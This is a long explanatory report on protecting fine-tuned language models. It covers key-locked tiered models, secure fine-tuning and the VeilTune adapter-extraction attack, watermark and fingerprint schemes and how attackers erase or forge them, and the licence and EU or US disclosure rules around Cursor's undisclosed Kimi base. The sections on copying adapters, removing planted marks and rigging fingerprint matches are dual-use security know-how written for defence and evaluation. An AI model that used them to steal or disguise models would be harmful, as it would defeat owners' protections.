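El Feghali and colleagues publish all the weights and withhold only a key that rearranges about 5% of them. They call the result a *tiered language model*. To check that the public version doesn't pick up the private abilities, they trained two models, with 180 million and 650 million parameters.

The larger model learned Spanish through the key from 4 billion tokens of text. Its Spanish predictions improved steadily, but only with the key, while its English stayed the same with or without it. In a second test, the larger model learned to follow instructions. Another AI model compared its answers with a set of reference answers and preferred the larger model's answers more than 85% of the time with the key, but only about 15% of the time without it. The smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them perfectly with the key,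 but none without it.

The training overhead is modest. Training the rearranged version at one step in 20 was enough, which adds about 5% to the computation needed for pretraining. The public version also needed about 6% more steps to predict text as well as an ordinary model. If the two increases add together, the total is about 11%.

El Feghali and colleagues then tried three attacks on the model that had memorised the biographies:

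- They fine-tuned the public version on half of the biographies. It learned those but recalled none of the others, even after 100 passes through the data.
- They applied part of the key. Recall stayed near zero until they had more than 90% of it, and then rose steeply.
- They looked for the swappable weights by size. A simple detector found them with moderate success (an F1 score of 54.2%, where 100% is perfect), but this didn't reveal how to rearrange them.

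The first result doesn't show that a locked skill would be safe. The biographies were invented, so knowing one person's job and salary doesn't help predict another's, whereas examples of part of a skill often help with the rest. Researchers have used a small number of examples to unlock models protected by a password in the prompt, and the biography test can't rule out something similar for a language or a laboratory technique. An attacker could also ignore the lock and teach the public version Spanish from other Spanish text.

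The second result suggests that an attacker can't find the key by improving a guess bit by bit. El Feghali and colleagues point out that this isn't a cryptographic proof, and that they haven't tried a structured search for the key or analysed the model's internal activations. A more ordinary danger is that an authorised user might leak the key. The leaked key would work on every published copy of the weights, and the developer couldn't change the key for those copies.

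The design can have several levels of access. A 180-million-parameter model learned German, Turkish and Spanish, with each language unlocked by a successive key, and its public version hardly changed. This might let a developer give different customers access to different abilities without maintaining separate models.

### Training an adapter on someone else's data

The methods so far protect a finished product. But a seller may need a customer's data to train a model, for example when a software company improves its adapter with a hospital's records. The company doesn't want to give the hospital its adapter, and the hospital won't share its records.

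Several protocols let the two sides fine-tune the adapter together without the company seeing the data. They do this by showing the hospital some intermediate results at each step. *VeilTune* shows that these results are enough to copy the adapter. The hospital already has the public base, so it can attach an adapter of its own with the same structure and train it to minimise

Σ ‖(results from its own adapter) − (results it saw)‖²

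The researchers attacked three protocols, using RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, to classify short texts. One protocol, SAP, reveals internal representations of the text. An adapter copied from a single batch of 32 examples gave the same answer as the original on 99.2% of test sentences in a film-review task. The other two protocols, PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning, reveal only the model's scores for each possible answer, and copies made from those scores agreed with the original about 94% of the time.

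To reach the second figure, the attacker had to slip extra public sentences into its batches, because the scores on its own examples gave it little information. On the three easier tasks, a model that the data owner trained without the company's help already agreed with the company's adapter up to 92.2% of the time. The leak from scores made more difference on the hardest task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. There the copies agreed with the original 82.9% to 93.0% of the time across all three protocols, compared with at most 72.4% for a model the data owner trained alone.

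The remedy is to hide every intermediate result with *secure multi-party computation*. The two sides split each secret number into random-looking shares, so 7 might become 52 for the hospital and −45 for the company. Neither side can learn anything about the number from its own share, but together they can add and multiply shared numbers without reconstructing them. *VeilTune* runs all of training this way, and only the company receives the final adapter.

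Multiplying by the base model's public weights is easy because each side can do it alone. Most of the overhead comes from the other operations, which require the two sides to exchange messages. The arithmetic also occasionally fails and produces an enormous number. The system detects the training steps where this happens and discards them without revealing to either side which ones they were. It discarded about 10% of steps in the film-review task and half of them in a task with longer texts. Even so, accuracy was within 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of ordinary training.

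Training on the film reviews took 2.5 hours over a fast local network, and each side exchanged 3.9 terabytes of data. Over a slower connection it took 27.7 hours. The run on the fast network was quicker than SecP-Tuning, which reports 8.8 hours and 14.2 terabytes on different hardware. But the training set had only 32 sentences. If each sentence required roughly as much time and data, training on a hospital's full records would be infeasible, and current base models are hundreds of times larger than RoBERTa-large.

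The guarantee also assumes that both sides follow the protocol and that an independent party supplies some of the random numbers, and it covers only training. If the company then sells access to the product, customers can try to copy it from its answers. The company also has an adapter trained on the hospital's records, so it could use membership inference to test whether a particular patient's records were among them.

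### Comparing the methods

| Method | What stays secret | Main cost | What a customer can do | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEESlice | The slices trained on private data | Training in a special way; image classifiers several times slower than unprotected ones | Run the product without uploading data | Vision transformers with about 300 million parameters |
| The stronger disguise of Zhou and colleagues | The fine-tuned weights, if the disguise holds | Disguising the weights again and again; extra work in the enclave | Run the product without uploading data | 1.5 billion parameters |
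| SOLID | A few of the first layers | Running those layers in an enclave | Run the model without uploading data, and fine-tune most of it | 70 billion parameters |
| Tiered language models | The key | Pretraining from scratch, plus about 11% | Use and retrain the public version; unlock the rest with a key | 650 million parameters |
| VeilTune | The adapter and the customer's data, during training | Terabytes of communication for 32 sentences | Contribute data without showing it | About 355 million parameters |

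TEESlice fits the typical seller best because it is designed for an attacker who already has the base, and it hides everything else. A seller that already trains adapters could adopt it without losing much accuracy. But the evidence for TEESlice comes from small models and simple tasks, so it may not work as well for a product the size of Tenet. SOLID has the best evidence on large models, but its tests did not include an attacker with a public base.

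Better hardware may make some of these compromises unnecessary. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips can act as enclaves, so a bank with its own data centre may be able to keep a whole model inside one. Li and colleagues argued in 2024 that such chips wouldn't replace TEESlice, because they couldn't yet protect a model spread over several of them and cost far more than ordinary ones. Nvidia's H100 then cost about $30,000, and a good consumer graphics card less than $2,000. For phones and ordinary office computers, splitting the model is still the more realistic option.

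None of these methods by itself hides which base a product uses. TEESlice puts the unaltered base on an exposed chip, where anyone with access to the machine can compare it with public files. SOLID leaves most layers exposed. A tiered model is a published base, and VeilTune requires both sides to have the base before they start. An enclave that held the whole product would hide the weights, but the customer could still send it 160 exam questions and compare its mistakes with those of public models. A seller can make the base harder to recognise only by changing how the product behaves, as with image classifiers that reuse fewer layers.

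## Do watermarks and fingerprints prove ownership

In 2024 the developers of Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images, withdrew it after outsiders used black-box tests to show that it came from another open model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) cites Llama3-V as an example of a model released without proper credit. Public scrutiny was enough to get that model withdrawn, but a company that denies copying can ask how often the test links unrelated models and whether the accuser could have rigged it.

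### Three kinds of evidence

A developer can plant a mark in a model's weights or behaviour before release, usually by training the model to react in a particular way to inputs that only the developer knows. It can also mark the text the model writes, or rely on natural traits from ordinary training, such as the shared mistakes and the training order that black-box tests look for. Researchers use "watermark" and "fingerprint" loosely, and *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) counts both planted marks and natural traits as model fingerprints.

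To mark text, the software that runs the model usually uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each step, based on the words just before, and makes the green words slightly more likely. If half of all words are green, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 would be 5.7 standard deviations above the average, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 100 million unmarked texts.

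A detected watermark is good evidence that a text came from a marked service, but it is much less useful for tracing a downloaded model, because the seller runs the model with its own software and can leave out the marking step. A developer could train the watermark into the weights instead, but Kuditipudi and colleagues note that fine-tuning often destroys a base model's watermarks.

Natural traits can't make a model worse and need no preparation, so a developer can test for them long after releasing the model. A planted mark changes the model slightly, but the developer can choose one that unrelated models would almost never show.

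### A secret list of questions

The simplest planted mark is an unusual question with a trained answer, as described earlier. A developer can plant a list of these pairs and count how many of the secret answers a suspected product gives.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the list has 20 questions and that an unrelated model would give each secret answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The chance that it gives exactly five of them is

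C(20, 5) × 0.001⁵ × 0.999¹⁵ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹

where C(20, 5) is the number of ways to choose five questions from 20, which is 15,504. The result is about 1 in 65 billion, and including the chance of six or more barely changes it.

| Secret answers given, out of 20 | Chance for an unrelated model |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 2% |
| At least 2 | 1 in 5,300 |
| At least 3 | 1 in 890,000 |
| At least 5 | 1 in 65 billion |

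So even if fine-tuning removes 15 of the 20 answers, the developer can still rule out luck. Two answers would be too few when searching a whole market, because about two in every 10,000 unrelated products would give that many by chance.

The 1 in 1,000 figure has to come from tests on unrelated models. If the true figure were 1 in 10, an unrelated model would give five or more secret answers about 4% of the time. The calculation also assumes the answers are independent. If the list had leaked and another developer had trained on it, one match would make the others far more likely.

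### How well a planted mark survives

Ordinary fine-tuning can erase far more than 15 answers out of 20. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) tested HashChain, an earlier scheme that plants natural-looking questions in this way. On four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, HashChain recovered at least 90% of its secret answers before fine-tuning and none after each of 12 fine-tuning runs.

EverTracer plants memories of ordinary text instead. The developer fine-tunes the model on 100 news texts until it remembers them, and trains a separate reference model on 1,000 other texts from the same collection. To check a product, the developer measures how much more probable the product finds each planted text than slightly reworded versions of it:

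signal = (the original's advantage in the product) − (its advantage in the reference model)

A model that has memorised a text should assign a much higher probability to its exact wording than to other wordings. Testing for this is membership inference used as a defence. The queries are hard to spot because they look like normal news, but the test only works if the product's API returns token probabilities.

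Xu and colleagues count a planted text as recognised if its signal exceeds a cut-off that at most 5% of unseen texts exceed. They used two collections of news, XSum and AG News:

| Change to the marked model | Planted texts recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 97–100% |
| Fine-tuning, XSum texts | 82–98% in 11 runs, 15% in the other |
| Fine-tuning, AG News texts | 18–90% |
| Pruning (removing 5–20% of the model), AG News texts | 13–72% |

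The mark also remained detectable when Xu and colleagues merged a marked Mistral model with an unmarked one and gave the marked model a weight of only 0.1. The reference model raised recognition from 12% to 79% for one fine-tuned version of Llama 2.

The weakest results are stronger evidence than they look, but they are not proof. An unrelated model should show about five of the 100 texts by chance. If the texts behave independently, it would show 13 or more in about one of every 700 tests. A developer could reasonably investigate a single suspect on that basis, but testing 10,000 unrelated products would produce about 14 such results. Xu and colleagues did not test deliberate attempts to erase the memories.

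### Comparing the weights

Even when the suspect has published its weights or an auditor can inspect them, comparing the two models' weights number by number isn't enough, because a company can change a model's weights without changing its answers. For example, if it doubles one matrix and halves the next, both look different but their product is the same.

Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, use quantities that stay the same after such changes. Each attention step in a language model uses two weight matrices, Q and K, which affect the result only through their product. If a company multiplies Q by some invertible matrix C, it has to undo the effect in K to keep the model working, and C then cancels out:

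(QC)(KC⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = QCC⁻¹Kᵀ = QKᵀ

(The raised T means swapping a matrix's rows and columns.) For each of the first eight layers, SELF takes the 256 largest *singular values* of this product, which describe how strongly the product stretches its input in different directions. It also takes 256 eigenvalues, a related measure, from the same matrices multiplied in the other order. It then rescales both sets and adds up the differences between the two models. SELF treats a total below 24 as evidence that one model descends from the other or that they share a parent.

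The first layers work best, probably because, as Billa found, fine-tuning tends to change them least. When Zhang and colleagues used the last eight layers instead, some unrelated models looked more alike than some related ones.

Llama 2's chat version was 0.8 away from its base. CodeLlama, which had trained on another 500 billion tokens, was 12.7 away, and the nearest unrelated model was 34.5 away. On a benchmark of 65 models from seven families, SELF was right 99.6% of the time. Its main failure was a merged model that contained only a small share of its parent, TinyLlama. The 99.6% slightly overstates SELF's accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-off of 24 partly for its performance on this benchmark. However, any cut-off from 22 to 26 would have scored above 99%.

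*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares models by how they process text. The method runs 200 texts through each model and records how much each layer changes the model's internal representation of the text, whether that change is larger or smaller than the previous layer's, and how far the representation has moved from where it started. Two models count as related if these records have a similarity of at least 0.5.

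They compared this method with older ones on 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models:

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs detected | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICS | Weights | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Internal representations | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Responses to chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Attention patterns | 100% | 28.6% |
| Computational trajectories | Changes from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

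The similarity stayed above 0.99 after fine-tuning on as many as 700 billion tokens. It was at least 0.88 after pruning and about 0.8 after merging.

REEF would have wrongly flagged every innocent developer in this test. Part of the problem is statistical. With 200 texts, the standard similarity measure gave two unrelated sets of random numbers a score of 0.976 out of 1, while a corrected version gave them 0.001. Even with the correction, unrelated language models scored between 0.61 and 0.80, probably because models trained on similar text learn similar representations.

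Zhang and colleagues also tested REEF on seven models unrelated to Llama 2, using questions from the same public collection, and got scores of 0.19 to 0.24. Tang and colleagues found that every unrelated pair scored above 0.5. The two studies tested different models, but the gap is so large that two experts could apply the same method to one dispute and reach opposite conclusions. A court would need to set the exact procedure before either side ran the test.

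Neither SELF nor the trajectory method gives the probability of a false match. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) comes closer to a formal standard of proof by calculating an exact p-value for the hypothesis that two models started training from independent random weights. The test identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open models. The p-value is exact only under assumptions about how the developers designed and trained the models. A second test can work even when someone has deliberately rearranged the weights, but its results only approximate p-values.

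### When someone tries to remove the mark

Nasery and colleagues defeated ten black-box fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful.

A determined copier may be able to remove a mark, so a test that finds none doesn't prove that a company didn't copy the model. Finding a mark is still strong evidence of copying, because removing marks from copies doesn't make them appear in unrelated models. A developer may therefore be able to prove its case against a careless copier who leaves the mark in.

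Of the ten schemes, Nasery and colleagues considered a watermark limited to one subject area more secure than those that rely on memorised answers. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes one such watermark. The developer trains the model to favour green words only when it writes about a chosen subject. To check for the watermark, the developer joins the answers to several questions into one long text and counts the green words, so the usual statistics for text watermarks still apply.

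*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) also avoids fixed answers. It spreads the mark across the ways the model expresses meaning within one subject, and reports that the mark survives fine-tuning, pruning and changes to the product's inputs and outputs. The mark also survived when someone trained a new model on the marked model's answers, a kind of copying that fingerprints for image classifiers often failed to detect.

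Part of the secret may also leak. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tested an attacker who had half of the secret examples and trained an adapter to erase them. The attack could erase the leaked examples, but the unleaked ones kept more of the signal when the developer had divided the mark into separate parts, and eight parts held up better than four.

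These results are encouraging, but the designers of the ten earlier schemes also reported that their marks were robust. The newer schemes need testing by people trying to break them.

### Recognising a stolen adapter

When a seller suspects a rival of stealing its fine-tuned model, both companies may have started from the same public base. SELF measures almost the same distance from Llama 2 for a finance version of Llama 2 (0.85) and the chatbot Vicuna (0.86), although different developers made them. A match with the base is therefore no evidence that either developer copied the other.

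Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, remove the base's contribution first. They send the same input to the suspect service and to their own copy of the public base, and subtract:

residual = (service's output) − (base's output)

The remainder is the effect of the adapter. The seller can calculate the residuals for its own product too and check whether the two sets have the same pattern.

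In the hardest test, the adapters had the same base, task, type and rank, and differed only in their training runs. A true match ranked above a false one 94% of the time. At a cut-off meant to catch 95% of true matches, the method wrongly linked 10% of independently trained adapters.

That error rate is too high for searching a market. If 10 of 1,000 similar services used a stolen adapter, the seller would catch nine or ten and wrongly suspect about 99 others. The test would be more useful against one rival the seller already had reason to suspect, such as a company that had hired the engineer who trained the adapter. The evidence is also limited to five test services, all built on BERT, an older language model that sorted pairs of sentences into categories.

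The seller also needs detailed scores from the suspect service. When Yao and colleagues used residuals to guess what type of adapter a service had, their guesses were no better than chance if the service returned only labels, and little better than chance if it returned free text. Most commercial chatbots return only text, so this method probably couldn't protect a product like Tenet.

A rival can use the same tool to learn part of a seller's recipe. With full scores, Yao and colleagues identified the fine-tuning method in 8 of 12 cases on BERT and 21 of 24 on a similar model, where guessing would be right a quarter of the time. They could also estimate an adapter's rank on some tasks. Rounding the scores didn't prevent this. But knowing the adapter type didn't reduce the number of queries needed to copy the product.

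A seller that gives its adapter to customers can put a watermark in it. *AuthenLoRA* (2025) does this for adapters that make an image generator produce images in a particular style. Each customer's copy adds an invisible identifier to every image it produces, so if a copy leaks, the seller can tell from the images which customer it came from.

### False accusations and forged marks

The accuser may be making a false claim of ownership. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In one, someone takes another company's finished model, finds or adds a pattern in it, and claims the pattern as their own mark. A dated record settles that dispute if the real owner registered the model before releasing it. The forger needed the model to make the mark, so the forger can't have an earlier date.

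A false accusation is harder to detect because the accuser can prepare it before the other model exists. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes how. A dishonest developer trains its own model, designs a fingerprint that other companies' models are also likely to match, and registers both with a trusted third party. When a competitor releases an independent model, the developer claims it is a copy. The registration date and the fingerprint match are both genuine. In tests of three existing methods, independent models appeared at least as similar to the accuser's model as real copies did.

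Some fingerprints make this easier because the accuser chooses the inputs. Zhang and colleagues searched for an input that would make Llama 2 and an unrelated Qwen model look alike to a method called HuRef, and raised the similarity from 28% to 95% without changing either model. SELF avoids the problem by using no inputs. *FIT-Print* requires the fingerprint to produce a result fixed in advance, though Zhang and colleagues think such fingerprints could still match unrelated models, with more difficulty.

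A judge could catch many false accusations by running the accuser's test on several models that both sides agree are unrelated. If those match too, the test doesn't support the accusation. Nikolić and colleagues use the same controls. The judge should choose the models, since an accuser could pick ones that happen not to match.

The judge also must be able to check a secret list without making it public. A developer can publish a checksum of the list on the day it releases the model and give the list to an independent verifier. The checksum later proves that nobody changed the questions to fit the suspect's answers. Every question the verifier sends to a product ends up in the seller's logs, so the verifier should use only a few at a time. In the invented example, five questions that all produced their secret answers would be enough, and the other 15 would remain for the next dispute.

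Secrecy matters for white-box tests too. When Tang and colleagues let an attacker train against the exact texts used in their comparison, the attacker could make a copy look completely unrelated. The copy's similarity stayed above 0.5 on texts the attacker had never seen. So the verifier should choose the texts, and neither side should have them before the test.

Kuditipudi and colleagues' training-order test doesn't rely on a secret. Developers that won't publish their data could show the training order to a verifier in confidence, but everyone else would then have to trust the verifier's result.

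## Who is entitled to know the base model: licences and law

Whether a seller has to name its product's base model depends on the base model's licence, the seller's contracts and, in the European Union, how much the seller changed the model. Proving which base model the seller used doesn't settle the question. The coding tool Cursor is a well-documented test of these rules, because a user revealed its base model and both the seller and the base model's developer responded publicly the next day.

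### How Cursor's base model became public

On 19 March 2026 Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, launched a coding model called Composer 2. Cursor's announcement, *Introducing Composer 2*, attributed the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining starts from an already pretrained model, so a specialist might have wondered whose model Cursor had used, but the post did not name another company's model.

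A developer known as Fynn found the answer within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn sent Cursor's requests through a proxy, a program that relays and records traffic. One request contained the model's internal name, "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast", which pointed to Kimi K2.5, an earlier model from Moonshot, the developer of K3. The discovery needed no statistical test, list of candidates or control models. The name also revealed part of the training method, since "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it quickly did so again.

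An internal name does not prove which base model was used, so the firm evidence came from the companies themselves. On 20 March Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, wrote in a post reproduced by Dataconomy that the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing used for the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Robinson added that Cursor was following the licence.

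Moonshot backed this up the same day in a statement that Willison (2026) published in full. It said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation. It also said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, which hosts models, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog", as quoted in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

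The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gave a fuller account. It cites a web page the team opened on 24 March, four days after the admission. Cursor chose K2.5 after testing how well candidate models predicted its private code, what they knew about programming, and how well they tracked a program's state. It also considered how efficiently each would run. Cursor then trained K2.5 further on a large collection of code and used reinforcement learning to update all the weights.

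The technical report also gives scores for the base and the finished product:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by its developer | Composer 1.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 44.2 | 61.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 65.9 | 73.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 61.7 |

On CursorBench, unmodified K2.5 did worse than the model Cursor was already selling, so Cursor could have named K2.5 as the base and still shown that its own training added a lot. But CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, and Cursor trained Composer 2 in the same software it used for testing. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 barely beat the score Moonshot reported for K2.5. A customer deciding whether to pay for Composer 2 or use K2.5 directly would have wanted both comparisons, and couldn't make either without knowing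 the base.

It is unclear whether a black-box test would have identified K2.5, because Composer 2 had, by Robinson's figure, four times as much training as its base. The training-order test works well even after heavy retraining, but it would require access to Moonshot's training data. Sellers who train this heavily may be able to hide their base from outside tests, provided their software doesn't send the base model's name to users' computers.

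Cursor kept using K2.5 after the exposure. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, started from the same base, and that Cursor is now training new models from scratch.

### What the Kimi licence required

Moonshot released K2.5 under the MIT licence, a short and permissive software licence, with one added condition. Tepix, a user of the forum Hacker News, posted the text. The condition applies if a company uses the model, or any work derived from it, for a commercial product or service that has either

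- more than 100 million monthly active users, or
- more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

The company must then "prominently display 'Kimi K2.5'" on the product's user interface. A blog post or technical report would not be enough.

Cursor had over a million daily users, which suggests it was far below the first threshold. But in February 2026 its revenue was running at about $2 billion a year. That is roughly $167 million a month, more than eight times the second threshold. Under the standard licence, Cursor would probably have had to show the name "Kimi K2.5" to everyone who used Composer 2. VentureBeat wrote that Cursor may not have met this requirement at first.

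Moonshot's statement matters because a licensor can agree to different terms with a particular customer. If Moonshot's agreement with Fireworks waived the display requirement, Cursor did not breach the licence by leaving the name out. Neither Moonshot nor Fireworks has published the agreement. Moonshot's public approval makes a dispute unlikely, but it doesn't show what the terms were when Cursor launched the product.

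An attribution clause is a weak guarantee for customers because it is a promise to the base developer, which can privately waive it in return for money or some other benefit. Cursor's users were not a party to that agreement and probably couldn't enforce it.

The clause is also vague in places. *A new kind of badgeware license?* (Maffulli, 2025) raised it on the Open Source Initiative's licensing mailing list when Moonshot first used it, for Kimi K2 in July 2025. ("Badgeware" is software whose licence obliges users to display the maker's name.) Duan (2025) replied by asking whether a company that uses Kimi only to clean a dataset, and then trains its own model on that data, has used Kimi "for" its product. Duan also asked what counts as a derivative work, and how to count monthly users when the licence lets companies pass the model on to others.

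This ambiguity does little to help Cursor, because it trained K2.5's weights directly. It matters more for a company that trains a new model on Kimi's answers. A black-box test might find some resemblance between the two models, but that would not show that the company had to credit Moonshot.

### Other licences

Different base models would have put Cursor under quite different duties:

| Base model's licence | When the duty applies | What the seller must do |
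|---|---|---|
| Plain MIT or Apache 2.0 | When the seller gives someone a copy of the model | Pass on the copyright and licence notices |
| Meta's Llama 4 licence | When the seller distributes the model or offers a product that contains it | Display "Built with Llama", and start the new model's name with "Llama" |
| Kimi K2.5 | When the product passes either size threshold | Display "Kimi K2.5" on the user interface |
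| Kimi K3 | When a company that sells access to models has revenue above $20 million in any 12 months | Make a separate agreement with Moonshot |

A permissive licence requires almost nothing of a seller that offers only an API, because customers never receive a copy of the weights. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models under one such licence, Apache 2.0, so a seller can fine-tune one of them and run it on its own servers without mentioning Alibaba. If the same seller installs the model on a hospital's computers, it must include the licence notices, which the hospital can read.

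Meta's terms require much more. Its display requirement applies to companies of any size, so even a two-person startup must comply, although it may put the notice on a website or in the documentation instead of in the product. The naming rule is harder to satisfy discreetly. If Cursor had built on Llama 4, it would have had to call its model something like "Llama Composer 2". Meta also requires a separate licence from companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when it released the model.

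The Kimi K3 licence moves from public credit towards private permission, through a separate agreement with Moonshot. Its threshold is $20 million a year, compared with $240 million a year in revenue for K2.5, though it covers a narrower group of companies. Moonshot learns from the agreement who is using the model, which a base developer needs to know to collect fees, but the seller's customers may learn nothing from it.

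Base developers may also struggle to enforce these terms. If Henderson and Lemley are right that copyright largely does not cover model weights, a developer would have to rely on contract law, and a seller that obtained the weights from someone else might never have accepted the contract.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose model, meaning roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the European market under its own name. The Act distinguishes between three audiences:

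| Who receives the information | What the provider owes them | Does it reveal the base model? |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Technical documentation on the model's design, training, data and computing, if they ask for it | In practice, yes; officials must protect trade secrets |
| Companies that build the model into their own AI systems | Documentation of what the model can and can't do, and how to integrate it | Not necessarily, although the form in the EU's voluntary code of practice asks for it |
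| The public | A summary of the content used for training | Yes, if the model is a modified version of another general-purpose model |

The last row comes from the European Commission's July 2025 template for the public summary. A provider that modified someone else's general-purpose model must name that model under "model dependencies". Trade-secret law would hardly protect the name once it is public.

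The middle row covers customers that build the model into their own AI products, such as a software company, but not those that only use the finished product, such as a law firm or a programmer.

A provider that publishes its model's weights under a free and open licence need not prepare the first two kinds of documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. It must still publish the summary. The Commission's guidelines accept licences that require credit, but not those that require a separate commercial agreement for some uses. K2.5's display clause might therefore be acceptable, but K3's terms probably wouldn't be.

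### When a seller becomes a provider

Whether a seller that modifies a model becomes its provider depends on the one-third computing threshold in the Commission's guidelines. If the seller contributed a share s of all the computing behind the finished product, the ratio is

seller's computing ÷ base's computing = s ÷ (1 − s)

The ratio reaches the one-third threshold when s is 25%. Robinson put Cursor's share at about 75%, which gives a ratio of 3, nine times the threshold. Robinson's figure is a rough estimate from a social media post, and the Commission might count compute differently. But for Composer 2 to fall below the threshold, Cursor would have had to overstate its own training relative to the base's by a factor of about nine.

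On those figures, Cursor would count as a provider if it offered Composer 2 in the European Union, and would have to name K2.5 in a public summary. Cursor's best argument against this might be that Composer 2 is too specialised to be a general-purpose model. The guidelines exclude models that do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech. A model that plans work, searches the web and answers questions in ordinary language seems much broader, even if nearly all of its work is programming.

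A modifier's duties cover only the modification. Cursor would have to summarise the code and other data it added, while Moonshot would remain responsible for describing what went into K2.5.

Some sellers won't know how much computing went into their base model and have no way to estimate it. For ordinary models, the guidelines then use a fixed threshold, a third of 10²³ operations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so for a model like K2.5, which uses 32 billion parameters at a time, the seller would cross the line at

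(10²³ ÷ 3) ÷ (6 × 32 billion) ≈ 170 billion tokens

That is a lot of text for fine-tuning but little for pretraining. The fixed threshold is a hundred times higher for base models that count as a systemic risk.

The threshold lets a seller that adds very little training withhold the name of its base model, even though that seller's product is the most likely to have retained the base model's flaws. Harvey named K3 although it was probably well below the threshold. Cursor trained heavily enough that it was probably required to name K2.5, but it did not.

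Another part of the Act partly fills this gap. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must explain in their technical documentation how they used pretrained systems from other companies. That information goes to regulators, not to the applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules.

The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. Its original timetable allowed the Commission to fine providers from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

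### Proposals in the United States

American officials have asked about base models mostly because of where the models come from. In April 2026 the chairmen of two House committees opened an investigation into Anysphere and Airbnb. *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) singled out Composer 2. The committees asked both companies how they had chosen their models and requested their communications with Chinese developers, according to *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026).

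Their joint report followed on 20 November. It warns that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products "without disclosing its origin" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It compares this with the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace, and argues that derived models are much harder to find than hardware.

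The committees recommend a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A bill of materials lists the components of a software product. These recommendations are not law, and Bot Mutiny found no allegation in the committees' account that any of the three companies had broken the law.

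The companies' statements to the committees suggest that such a list could be complicated. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models with computing and serving costs of at least $5,000 per family, its threshold for more than trivial use. It said replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, while it could move most other uses almost immediately. A list that included only the main chatbot's base model would omit most of these models.

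Officials from the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed a simpler measure, which would require companies using Chinese models to say so on their websites, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. It was not clear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. John Moolenaar, one of the investigating chairmen, welcomed it.

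The plan is meant to discourage companies from using these models without banning them, which gives some support to sellers who say they lose customers when they name a base. These sellers might want to add to a bare notice the kind of detail Airbnb gave Reuters. Airbnb said it used only a few Chinese models, ran them through American service providers and kept its data separate.

Customers would learn less from a rule limited to Chinese models than from a general one. The limited rule would give a useful warning to a customer worried about Chinese influence, but if researchers found a backdoor in an American or French base model, that customer couldn't use the rule's disclosures to find out which products were built on it. Officials would also have to decide how far back a notice must trace a model's origins. Thomson Reuters' larger model came from Alibaba by way of a British university,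 and a notice naming only the most recent developer would omit Alibaba.

### What a seller may keep secret, and from whom

A seller that fine-tunes an Apache-licensed Qwen model with a small adapter and offers it only through an API owes Alibaba no notice, because it hands out no copies. It is also well below the European threshold. It may generally keep the base model's name from its customers, the public and Alibaba, unless it sells a high-risk system or has promised in a contract to disclose the name.

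That freedom allows a seller to stay silent about the base model but not to lie about it. A seller that falsely tells customers it trained its model from scratch risks a claim for misrepresentation or an action under consumer-protection law. Cursor's launch post made no such claim. A seller that answered a direct question falsely would be in a worse position than one that refused to answer.

A company that builds its product on Llama must say so publicly, however small the company is. If it builds on K2.5, it may keep this private until the product grows large enough, and perhaps after that if Moonshot agrees. A large enough company selling access to K3 must reach an agreement with Moonshot, but the two can keep that agreement confidential.

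A seller that retrains its base model as heavily as Cursor did has the least freedom in Europe, where it probably has to publish the base model's name. It can still keep most of what it added confidential, because the public summary describes its training data only in broad terms and no rule requires it to publish the fine-tuned weights or the detailed training recipe. Regulators can ask for much of the recipe, but they must keep it confidential.

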